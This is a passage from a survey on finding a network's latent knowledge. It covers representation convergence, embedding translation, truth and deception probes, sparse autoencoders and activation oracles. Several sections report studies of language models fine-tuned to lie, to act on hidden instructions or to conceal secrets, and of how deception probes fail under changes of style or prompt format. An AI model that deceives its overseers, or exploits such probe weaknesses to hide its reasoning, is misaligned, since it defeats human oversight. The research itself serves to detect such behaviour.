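where the left side is the inner product of two vectors, $P(x_a,x_b)$ is the probability that the observations occur together, and $c$ is a constant. If two events occur together eight times as often as chance predicts, the logarithm is about 2.1. Since images and descriptions match one to one, this number is the same for both, and a vision model and a language model end up with the same distances between events. One set of vectors is then a shifted and rotated copy of the other, possibly also reflected. That is a much simpler translation than the natural latent theorem can promise.

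The real world doesn't meet the condition. One photograph has many possible captions, and Huh and colleagues doubt that language can convey a total solar eclipse or that an image can convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They also accept that systems built for narrow purposes, such as predicting protein structures, might not converge.

### Corrections for the size of the networks

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found two reasons larger networks can look more alike when they aren't. First, when vectors have many coordinates and there are few test inputs, even unrelated vectors correlate by chance. Some models in the original comparison had eight times as many coordinates as there were test inputs. Second, researchers tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with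 30 layers each allow 900 comparisons, so the best match is likely to score well by chance.

Their correction shuffles the captions, so that each image has the wrong one, and repeats the whole calculation 200 times. If $\tau$ is a score that only about 5% of the shuffles exceed, the corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

For example, a score of 0.5 with $\tau = 0.4$ becomes about 0.17. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction lowered the correlation between language ability and CKA from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between language ability and nearest-neighbour similarity stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which things are near each other but not on the distances between them. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the idealized proof also predicts matching distances.

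*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reaches a similar result by counting a shared neighbour only if both networks also place it at nearly the same distance. Agreement weakens as this requirement becomes stricter, but doesn't vanish. In a version of the test that uses the angle between vectors and compares their overall arrangement, 196 of 204 pairs still agreed more than chance predicts under a strict requirement, and 123 did under one ten times stricter.

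### Larger test sets

The original test used only 1,024 images and captions. In a set that small, an image of a particular car may have no close match, so both models pick some other vehicle and appear to agree. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, searched for neighbours in much larger collections. For one vision model and one language model, the results were:

| Neighbours counted | 1,024 items | 15 million items |
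|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |

These scores are far above chance. But pairs of models of the same kind, such as two vision models, kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections, so a harder test doesn't fully explain the fall. Agreement between images and text stays stable if the number of neighbours is kept at 1% of the collection. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently. They think the agreement that survived Gröger and colleagues' correction is also at the level of broad categories, because ten neighbours among 1,024 items is about 1% too.

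On a set of labelled photographs, longer captions improved agreement between images and text only until they reached 100 to 250 words. Agreement was then 51–58% of that between vision models when measured by RSA, and 83–92% when measured by CKA, which mostly reflects the broadest differences.

They also tested whether the trend had continued, using 55 language models. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the old trend line predicted recent models' agreement with vision models less accurately than guessing the recent models' average. On two measures closer to text prediction, the trend partly continued. They used the same vision models throughout, so the results don't show what would happen if both kinds of model improved together.

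For ontology identification, the loss of detail matters more than the average agreement. Agreement between images and text is weaker for fine distinctions, such as telling a diamond from a convincing fake, than for broad ones, such as telling minerals from animals.

### Translating embeddings without paired examples

Agreement is much stronger between models that all process text. A text embedding is a vector that summarizes a passage, so that passages with similar meanings have similar vectors. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, trained a network called vec2vec to translate one model's embeddings into another's without ever seeing the same passage embedded by both. It converts vectors from each model into a common space and out again, and its training rewards four things:

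- Other networks, trained to spot translations, can't tell translated vectors from genuine ones.
- A vector converted into the common space and straight back to its own model stays nearly the same.
- A vector translated to the other model and back returns to nearly the same place.
- Translation preserves the similarities between vectors.

For one pair of models, translations matched the right passage 91% of the time. The rate fell to about zero when either the reward for translating back from the other model or the reward for preserving similarities was removed.

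The main tests used five models. Three of them came from the same underlying network, BERT, and their vectors were so compatible that passages could usually be matched without translation. The more informative results are for models with different origins, where untranslated vectors were useless:

| Test passages | Passages to choose from | Right passage ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text, as in training | 8,192 | 82–100% |
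| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |
| Wikipedia text, to or from CLIP | 8,192 | 0–72% |

(CLIP is a model trained on images and their captions.) The translations also preserved some meaning. For some pairs of models, Jha and colleagues reconstructed text from translated vectors, and a language model judged that this text revealed information from 80% of a sample of company emails.

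Training was unreliable. With unrelated models, only 3 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy in the time allowed, so Jha and colleagues used the best of several runs. Training also required a lot of data. Using 50,000 embeddings from one of the models worked nearly as well as using a million, but using 10,000 gave an accuracy of only 1%.

The method resembles de Blanc's and has the same weakness. It can't tell a diamond from a flawless fake if swapping them would leave the structure unchanged. *From Plato to Aristotle* likewise notes that translation without paired examples depends on whether each space alone contains enough information to identify the match.

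### Shared data or a shared world

These results don't show why the networks form similar concepts. The platonic explanation is that the world has a structure that any good predictor must find. A more modest explanation is that the networks learned from similar records. People took the photographs, usually of objects about as large as themselves, and wrote captions about whatever they found worth mentioning. Adding medical scans and satellite images would broaden the data, but people also designed the scanners and satellites and decided where to point them. Koepke and colleagues consider similarity on broad categories unsurprising because the models share so much internet data.

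Similar network designs can also make representations similar. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights had a CKA similarity of 0.864, compared with 0.612 after training. It attributes the initial similarity to the models' similar architectures and the decrease to learning. The inputs matter too. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a representation depends on the test data as well as on the model.

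Separating these explanations would require an experiment that varies the world and the records independently. Researchers could build several simulated worlds with different physical laws, and several artificial observers with different sensors and different rules about what to record. If the world forces convergence, networks that learn about the same world from different observers should agree in detail. If the records are responsible, networks should instead agree when they share an observer, even if their worlds differ. Untrained networks would show how much of the agreement comes from architecture. This experiment would extend Wentworth's proposal to train various networks on one simulation. There is little evidence of this kind so far, and *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence in networks that predict the results of actions as largely unexplored.

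Chess provides a partial test. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the program's internal representations. Since AlphaZero couldn't have learned these concepts from human games, the rules and the goal of winning must have led both people and the program to them. But chess is a small domain, its rules are exactly the same for people and the program, and the researchers were looking for concepts that people already had.

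### Chess concepts that grandmasters lacked

AlphaZero also had concepts that people did not. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for these without knowing in advance what they were. They used contrasting pairs of examples to find directions in AlphaZero's activations. A combination of activations that is consistently higher in one member of each pair may represent a concept that distinguishes them. They kept only concepts that were new to human chess and teachable.

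They then taught these concepts to four grandmasters, who studied how AlphaZero played in positions where the concepts applied, and the grandmasters' play improved. Four players are enough to show that such teaching can work, but too few to estimate how much a typical expert would gain.

This is encouraging for the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, because experts learned something from a network's activations that nobody had known to look for. A LessWrong post, *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero*, connects the study with unsupervised approaches to that problem. However, Schut and colleagues selected concepts that could be taught, while ARC's worst case concerns concepts that can't be. In chess, researchers can also test whether someone has learned a concept by using a strong program to evaluate their moves. The owner of the vault has no comparable check when the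 camera may be showing a false picture.

### From similar networks to human concepts

Two networks can have the same concepts as each other and still differ from people. A second copy of AlphaZero would share all of the first one's concepts, including those the grandmasters lacked. Huh and colleagues cite evidence that networks' representations partly resemble brain activity, which bears more directly on people. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives further predictions from their hypothesis, for example that larger models and models trained on more tasks should match brain data better. But a match with brain activity would also be an average over many inputs, and an average can hide a disagreement about one of them, as it did for diamond in the example of the five materials.

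Similarity also doesn't determine what a representation refers to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises this as the disjunction problem, in which the same pattern of activations might represent diamonds or anything that either is a diamond or looks like one. Two networks that both learn the broader concept can agree perfectly. Human-made data makes this more likely, because two networks trained on the same misleading camera footage could easily make the same mistake.

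Similarity between networks could make knowledge about one useful for understanding another. If researchers had found the concept of a diamond in a small network they understood well, a translation like vec2vec might help them find it in a larger one. They would still need to identify the concept in the small network and check the translation on cases where real diamonds and fakes look the same.

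## Probes that look for truth in a network's activations

Similarity between two networks doesn't show where either one represents a particular concept. To look for the concept, researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's activations as input and predicts a property of what the network is processing. Training the probe doesn't change the network. A probe that could predict whether a statement is true according to the network's world model would work as a direct translator for every yes-or-no question people can put into words.

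Most of this research uses language models, which are networks trained to predict text. A language model divides text into tokens (words or parts of words) and computes a list of activations for each token at every layer. In the usual design, information passes only from earlier tokens to later ones, so in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) attach their probes near the end of a statement, where the activations can reflect all of it.

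### A linear probe in two dimensions

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w\cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ holds the probe's weights, and $b$ is a constant. The function $\sigma$ turns a score of 0 into a probability of 0.5, and higher scores into higher probabilities. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction an input's activations lie.

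Suppose a network has only two activations. One is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The other is 2 if the things a statement mentions often go together in text, as Paris and the capital of France do, and −2 if they don't. A researcher trains a probe on the first two statements below and tests it on the others:

| Statement | Activations | Score | Probability of "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
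| Paris is the capital of France | (1, 2) | 5 | 99% |
| Paris is the capital of Spain | (−1, −2) | −5 | 1% |
| Paris is not the capital of Spain | (1, −2) | −3 | 5% |
| Paris is not the capital of France | (−1, 2) | 3 | 95% |

The scores come from a method called difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activations of the false statements from those of the true ones. This gives (2, 4), or weights of 1 and 2 after halving, with $b = 0$. The probe is right about both training statements but wrong about both negated ones, even though one activation perfectly indicates whether a statement is true. With all four statements in the training set, the difference is (2, 0), and the probe classifies all four correctly.

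Researchers usually report a probe's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the probe scores a random true statement higher than a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The first probe's AUROC of 0 on the negated statements means that it ranks every false statement above every true one.

Language models may have something like the first activation, because true sentences tend to occur near other true sentences. A model can therefore predict text better if it tracks whether what it has read so far is true.

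### Contrast-consistent search

In 2022, the best-known attempt to find such a direction used no labels at all. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to avoid human labels because people can't label questions they don't know the answers to. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), works as follows:

1. Turn each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
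2. Record the activations for both versions. Subtract the average over all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect which word comes last.
3. Train a linear probe that assigns probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ to the two versions, and minimize the average over all pairs of

$$\big[p^+ - (1-p^-)\big]^2 + \min\{p^+,p^-\}^2$$

4. Answer each new question with the average of $p^+$ and $1-p^-$.

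The first term measures consistency, since the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. A probe could satisfy it by assigning 0.5 to every statement, so the second term rewards confidence. The loss is 0.25 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, 0.05 for 0.9 and 0.2, and 0 for 1 and 0. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever reading was more accurate.

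They tried six models on ten datasets, which included film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. The averages leave out one model that had already trained on most of the datasets:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Asking the model, with its answers balanced between the two options | 67.2% |
| CCS | 71.2% |
| Linear probe trained with labels | 83.7% |

A probe trained without labels was therefore slightly more accurate than the model's own answers. The probe trained with labels shows that the activations contained much more information than CCS found.

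CCS also stayed accurate when prompts were misleading. When wrongly answered questions came before the real one, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. But Burns and colleagues noticed that correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the extra text may have confused the model instead of prompting it to give false answers. They did not test CCS on models that actively deceive people.

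They argued that the direction could be interpreted as truth because few other features of a language model would be consistent in this way. A polite statement, for example, usually has an equally polite negation, so a probe for politeness would give both the same probability and have a high loss.

### Other features that satisfy the loss

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a huge number of other features also minimize the loss. Any division of the questions into two groups gives such a feature. For example, the groups could be questions with an odd and an even number of letters. If $h(q)$ is 1 for questions in one group and 0 for the rest, then a probe with $p^+ = h(q)$ and $p^- = 1-h(q)$ has zero loss, because the two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is 0.

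The proof shows that such classifiers exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mostly on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. In one experiment, they randomly added either "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of prompts about film reviews. The unsupervised probes judged the reviews no better than chance. Many of the CCS probes instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

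In a more realistic version, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of whether the review was positive. In another, the examples in the prompt showed Alice classifying texts correctly unless they were about companies, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave her wrong answer for new texts about companies but were still accurate on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values. Farquhar and colleagues caution that a probe may seem to track Alice's opinion when it only detects whether her word and the final label match.

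The researchers planted these distractions, so the experiments don't show how often natural text contains equally prominent ones. But accuracy on a set of questions about common misconceptions also varied widely between prompts that a researcher might ordinarily choose. A probe trained with labels worked well throughout, so the activations still contained the right answers.

Other evidence suggests that the consistency term contributed little. A method that ignores consistency and looks only for the direction in which contrast pairs differ most scored 70.1% in the 2022 tests. It gave the same answers as CCS more often than their separate accuracies would predict. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the hidden assumption that, once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed, the most salient remaining difference is knowledge. In 2026, the AI company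 Anthropic was still testing how prominent features other than truth affect these methods and methods that train only on easy questions.

### Negated statements

Labels don't solve the problem by themselves. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on LLaMA 30b, a language model from Meta, using thousands of labelled statements about subjects such as animals, cities and chemical elements. They then tested the probes on a subject left out of training, first with ordinary statements and then with negated ones such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true. The ranges cover probes on three layers:

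| Test | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statements | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negated statements | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated statements, after more training | 53–60% | 57–63% |

The extra training included the ordinary version of every negated statement in the test, along with negated statements about the other subject. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in simple statements but not elsewhere, like the second activation in the example above. According to Farquhar and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann also found that CCS sometimes learns features unrelated to truth.

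Later work suggests that it matters which layer a probe reads. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple affirmative facts were nearly perfect on such facts from layer 4 onwards. On negated facts, the probes in layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, while probes in the middle layers worked well. High accuracy on the kind of facts a probe was trained on is therefore not enough to identify a good layer. The choice of layer doesn't fully explain the earlier failure, though, because Levinstein and Herrmann used the last layer and two others near the end of a 60-layer model.

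### "Quirky" language models

To test whether a probe can elicit knowledge that a model's false answers don't reveal, researchers need a model that answers falsely when it can answer correctly. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made 96 such models for *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* by fine-tuning eight models on each of twelve datasets. Each model learned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" was in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name was "Bob". In the addition dataset, for instance, a model prompted with "Bob" should accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

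The main test has the same structure as the vault example. Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on Alice's easy questions, the easiest quarter of each dataset, and tested them on Bob's hard questions, the hardest quarter. On Alice's questions, the correct answer is also the answer the model gives, so a probe could learn to track either. They measured the share of the performance gap that a probe recovers:

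$$\frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{probe}}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}$$

The ceiling is a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts, and the floor is a probe trained on Bob's wrong labels in his. On the hard questions, they averaged 0.87 and 0.53. The best probe reached 0.79:

| Training method | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
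| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 75% |
| Difference-in-means on contrast pairs | 72% |
| Logistic regression on single prompts | 68% |
| CCS, trained on Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| CCS, trained on all questions | 15% |

Logistic regression is the standard way to fit a linear probe to labels. When methods didn't also have to generalize from easy to hard questions, the best one recovered 89% of the gap. CCS did much worse when it used the unlabelled hard questions it was supposed to be able to learn from (last two rows), which weakens the case for unsupervised methods.

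The probes worked best in the middle layers. In later layers, some of them followed the model's false answers instead of the truth. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe's accuracy on its training distribution was close to its best across all layers.

They also tried mechanistic anomaly detection, using a detector fitted only to the probes' outputs on Alice's easy questions. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. Part of this could come from detecting the name, a shortcut that EleutherAI later found in related work. But a detector that reacted only to the name should have done equally well on every dataset. This one scored only 0.75 to 0.90 on three datasets where the model had barely learned to answer differently for Bob, and at least 0.94 on the others.

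These are some of the most encouraging results for eliciting latent knowledge. The probes work even when the model doesn't need the right answer to produce the wrong one. It might need the right answer in addition, where Bob's answer depends on the true sum. But in another dataset, the model judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and Bob's answer depends only on whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not". The best method recovered 86% of the gap there, compared with 81% in addition.

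However, every quirky model was also trained on correct answers to hard questions in Alice's prompts, and representing those answers internally helped it fit the training data. Developers who can't answer the hard questions can't provide this training. The results also got worse when Mallen and colleagues varied the wording of the prompts. For one model, Mistral 7B, the average over all methods fell from 63% to 41% of the gap.

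### Transfer between subjects and styles

Later studies disagree about how well a single truth direction works across tasks. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) tested three models with up to 8 billion parameters and found that probes trained on one task generally failed on others, though they did transfer among fact-recall tasks. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), however, reported that probes trained on simple factual statements did better on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, than probes trained on MMLU itself.

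*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these results by proposing that a network can contain both general truth directions and ones that apply only to one subject. Probes transferred well among most of the kinds of truth tested, such as truth by definition, truth in fiction and ethical truth. They failed on sycophantic lies and on lies in settings that invert the usual expectations. A probe trained on all of these together did well on each of them. The similarity between two probes' directions, adjusted for how the activations vary, accounted for 98% of the variation in how well they transferred.

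A general direction can therefore exist even if a probe trained on one subject doesn't find it, as in the example with Paris. Such a direction helps developers who can label every kind of case in advance, but a probe for an unexpected kind of lie still has to rely on transfer from its training examples.

Many recent probes look for deception, classifying whether the model is misleading someone rather than whether a statement is true. Researchers usually train these probes by instructing a model to be honest in some prompts and deceptive in others, so a probe can easily learn to detect differences between the prompts instead of deception. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly detected lies about science and history. But every lie came from a prompt that proposed a game of fiction, while the honest answers came from short, direct questions. As *Rift* acknowledges,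 the probe may only have learned to tell the two formats apart.

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, measured how the style of a text affects deception probes in models of four sizes. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data, but their performance collapsed when the style changed. Probes trained on varied styles averaged 0.979 to 0.983, even on styles that were not in their training data. A single direction reached only 0.61 to 0.80, so the information was spread over several directions.

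*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 probes. The design of the instructions given to the model explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance. Choosing the best single probe for all kinds of deception raised AUROC by 0.032. A separate probe for each kind would have raised it by 0.108, but that figure assumes each probe is chosen after seeing which one worked best.

### Models trained to deceive

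A model may also deceive people because training rewarded deception, which is the case that concerns ARC. To test a lie detector on such a model, researchers need evidence that the model represents the opposite of its output. According to a summary of *Did you lie?*, most existing models trained to lie don't meet this standard.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 new models that write out their reasoning before answering, and used that reasoning to verify that the models believed the contrary of what they answered. Cooney then compared four detectors: a second model that read the reasoning, a method that used the probabilities the tested model gave to possible words, and two probes. One probe reads the activations after the model is asked "Did you lie?".

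Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors worked better on more capable models when the models were prompted to lie. On models trained to lie, every detector that used activations or probabilities did much worse. The detector that read the models' reasoning still did well, with 82% accuracy averaged over lies and honest answers. This comparison favours it, because Cooney had selected models whose beliefs were visible in their reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

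*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) compares results from several groups and adds its own. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, and got AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on strategic deception left out of training. Taufeeque and colleagues tested probes outside their training domain on four models trained with reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards. The average was 0.376, with wide variation between models. Natarajan and colleagues reported 0.374 for one kind of prompted deception.

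These last two figures are below 0.5, so the probes were often ranking answers the wrong way round. *The Truth Was Never Gone* argues that this doesn't mean the models had lost track of the truth. When a model follows instructions to be truthful, the answer it gives is the true one, so a probe can learn to detect either. When the model deceives, the two are opposites. Probes trained on both truthful and deceptive cases had an AUROC of 1.000 at the final layer, where probes trained only on truthful cases scored close to zero. The probes trained on both even worked on a model that had learned from rewards to answer falsely in every case of a certain type.

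This is good evidence that the information survives, but it helps less with finding it in practice, because to train on a mixture, developers must already have examples of the model's deception labelled with the true answers. *The Truth Was Never Gone* also reports that an apparent difference between deception learned from rewards and deception on instruction did not recur in other model families, and that its hypotheses failed to explain why the readings reverse.

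A simpler alternative to probing models is to ask them whether their own statements are truthful. In 2025, Anthropic found that this gave an average AUROC of 0.82, including on lies that the models had learned in fine-tuning. But nobody had trained these models to defend their lies when questioned.

### When a pattern of activations counts as a belief

A probe that disagrees with a model's answer doesn't prove that the model is lying. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) notes that probes are often more accurate than a model's answers, which led some researchers to infer that models lie. The paper asks whether the disagreement has other causes. One possibility is that a probe trained on correct labels learns to combine several weak clues that the model never combines. The probe's correct answer then arguably doesn't reflect knowledge the model has.

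Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions that a representation should meet to count as belief-like:

- **Accuracy:** it should usually be right about things we would expect the model to know.
- **Coherence:** it should treat logically related statements consistently, for instance by not marking a statement and its negation as both true.
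- **Uniformity:** it should work in the same way across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model should rely on it in producing its answers.

None of these criteria is enough alone. CCS tests a form of coherence, but Farquhar and colleagues showed that arbitrary features can satisfy it. Levinstein and Herrmann's own probes were accurate on ordinary statements but failed on negated ones. The studies of transfer between subjects test uniformity, and their results are mixed.

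Whether the model uses the information is the hardest condition to check, because a probe only shows that the information is present. Researchers can test for use by changing the activations along the probe's direction and observing whether the model's answers change. Mallen and colleagues found that, in the quirky models, changes along difference-in-means directions had a much larger effect than changes along directions found by logistic regression. But a deceptive model may use its representation of the truth to plan the deception rather than to answer truthfully, and a test that only measures whether answers become truer could miss this.

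Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers should interpret AI systems in terms of their attitudes to propositions. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "the diamond is in the vault". A system might believe it, want it to be true, or give it a probability of 30%. Chalmers proposes as a central challenge for the field "thought logging", which would record all of a system's relevant attitudes over time, and considers probing as one possible method. A single probe falls far short of this because it answers one fixed question, whereas activation decoders can answer many. A probe that detects "the diamond is in the vault" must also distinguish believing this from wanting it to be true or attributing the belief to someone else.

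Shiller's *Two challenges for ELK* develops this last difficulty. The predictor that guards the diamond might keep track of the beliefs of a thief, a guard, and another superintelligent AI with the same sensors. If one of these imagined observers agreed with the predictor in every training case, a reporter might learn to read that observer's beliefs instead of the predictor's own. The predictor could also consist of several parts with different beliefs. Shiller compares relying on one part to finding out what the US Senate believes by asking a senator whose vote usually decides the outcome, which works only until the balance of power changes.

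This problem would remain even if training ruled out the human simulator, because the reporter would read the predictor's internal states but choose the wrong ones. Shiller adds that some beliefs may not be stored explicitly anywhere and have to be inferred from others. A reporter that infers them badly would be like a student who skips a few chapters of a novel and guesses what happened in them for the book report.

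### Truth and what people would say

The imagined observer could also be an ordinary person. Language models learn from what people write, so training strongly encourages them to represent what people would say about a statement. People also supply the labels for a truth probe. In easy cases, what people would say matches what is true, so these cases can't distinguish a probe for one from a probe for the other, just as they can't distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator.

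Suppose the second activation in the example with Paris is 2 if people would call a statement true and −2 if they would not. A probe trained on easy cases again gets weights of 1 and 2. If somebody then steals the diamond and fakes the video, the activations for "the diamond is in the vault" are (−1, 2). The score is 3, so the probe gives a 95% chance that the diamond is there. The probe behaves like the human simulator, even though the network's internal state, which it reads, contains the truth.

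If the truth activation were the larger one, at 2 or −2, and the other were 1 or −1, the weights would be 2 and 1 and the probe would correctly report that the diamond was gone. So the outcome depends on which feature is more prominent in the activations, and nobody can tell from the training cases which one that is. Labelled cases in which people are commonly mistaken would help separate the two features, but the probe might then track what well-informed people would say, like the reporters that imitate more thorough observers.

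Burns responded to this problem by arguing that a network probably has only a few truth-like features, so people could list them all and work out which one represents the network's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, arguing that a model that predicts internet text would benefit from representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people. Experiments with the quirky models show that a probe can follow the truth instead of a mistaken character, but the models' training included a character who was always right.

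Mallen and colleagues point out that a probe can add information even if it is no more accurate than people or the model's own answers, as long as it makes different mistakes. A probe that tracks what people would say doesn't meet this condition, because it makes the same mistakes they do.

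## Feature dictionaries and decoders that put activations into words

To build a truth probe, researchers start from a concept that people already have and look for a matching direction in the activations. They can also first list the network's own concepts, without deciding in advance what these should be, and then try to match them to human ones. This could reveal concepts nobody thought to look for, as the search for new chess concepts in AlphaZero did. But the matching is then a separate step, which can go wrong even if the list is right.

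### Sparse autoencoders

A network can represent many more concepts than a layer has activations, so a single activation rarely stands for one concept. Sparse autoencoders rely on the hypothesis that the activations for any one input are a sum of a few features from a much larger dictionary. The autoencoder is itself a small network. It converts the activations $h$ into a list of feature strengths $f$, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the activations:

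$$f = \max(0,\; W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d$$

The columns of $W_d$ are the features. In the standard version, training adjusts the weights and constants to minimize the average over many inputs of

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The left term penalizes poor reconstruction, the right term penalizes using features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Each feature's length is fixed at 1 because the autoencoder could otherwise avoid the penalty by making its features longer and their strengths smaller. Training the autoencoder doesn't require human labels.

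Suppose a layer has only two activations, and training has found three features: gemstones at (1, 0), theft at (0, 1) and insurance at (−0.6, −0.8). If the rows of $W_e$ are these same three vectors and the constants are zero, the autoencoder gives these results:

| Text | Concepts present | Activations | Features found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report of a jewel robbery | Gemstones 3, theft 4 | (3, 4) | Gemstones 3, theft 4 |
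| Insurance policy | Insurance 5 | (−3, −4) | Insurance 5 |
| Claim for stolen jewels | Gemstones 3, theft 4, insurance 5 | (0, 0) | None |

Strengths of 6, 8 and 5 would also rebuild the activations for the robbery, but they add up to 19 instead of 7, so the penalty rules them out. In the claim for stolen jewels, the three concepts cancel out and the autoencoder finds none of them. Two activations can represent three concepts only if texts rarely contain all three. Real layers have thousands of activations and their features overlap less, but the method still depends on few features being active at once.

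The features come without labels, and Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, list the usual ways to assign them. Researchers can read the texts in which a feature is most active, find the tokens whose vectors are most similar to it, or have a language model write a description. To choose which features to examine, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues multiply a feature's average strength in the relevant part of a prompt by $\log(1/d)$, where $d$ is how often the feature is active in general. A feature with an average strength of 2 that is active on one token in 1,000 scores 13.8, while one with an average strength of 10 that is active on half of all tokens scores 6.9.

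A label can fit all the examples and still be wrong. For example, a feature labelled "diamond" may be just as active for a convincing fake. A feature that matches no human concept is even harder to label, because a person or language model asked to describe it will probably name the nearest familiar concept.

For a concept people can already label, a probe has an advantage because it is trained on that concept, whereas a dictionary may have no feature for it or may split it among several. Tests in 2025 supported this. Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues compared classifiers built on autoencoder features with ordinary probes on more than a hundred datasets. They found no consistent benefit from the features, including when examples were scarce or labels were wrong. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also found that probes were better at detecting harmful requests, and gave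 sparse autoencoders a lower priority in its research.

Kenny Peng and colleagues replied that these results concern the wrong use of feature dictionaries, which are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. The reply is reasonable, but discovery is harder to score because researchers who don't know what a network represents can't easily tell what a dictionary has missed. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that a dictionary's coverage can have unpredictable gaps.

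### Activation oracles

An activation decoder replaces the list of labelled features with a language model that answers questions about activations in ordinary words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders of this kind to handle a wide range of questions. Each oracle starts as a copy of the model it will examine. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens, and after the second layer the researchers add the activations $v$ they want to ask about to the oracle's own activations $h$ at each placeholder:

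$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The scaling gives both vectors the same length, so the oracle can take activations from different layers. About a million training examples covered three kinds of task:

- **Questions about instructions:** a model has received an instruction, such as to speak like a pirate, and the oracle answers questions about it from the model's activations.
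- **Yes-or-no questions:** the oracle judges a property of a text, such as whether a review is positive or a statement is true.
- **Neighbouring text:** from the activations for 1 to 20 tokens, the oracle predicts the tokens that came before or after them. This needs no labels, so any text can serve as training data.

The main tests used models that Cywiński and colleagues had trained to keep secrets. One kind hints at a secret word but never states it, another follows a hidden instruction encoded in the prompt, and a third acts on the user's gender but denies knowing it. The oracle had not been trained on activations from any fine-tuned model. It found the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals, and the hidden instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. It also did better than those methods on gender, and matched or beat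 the best text-only method on two of the three kinds of secret.

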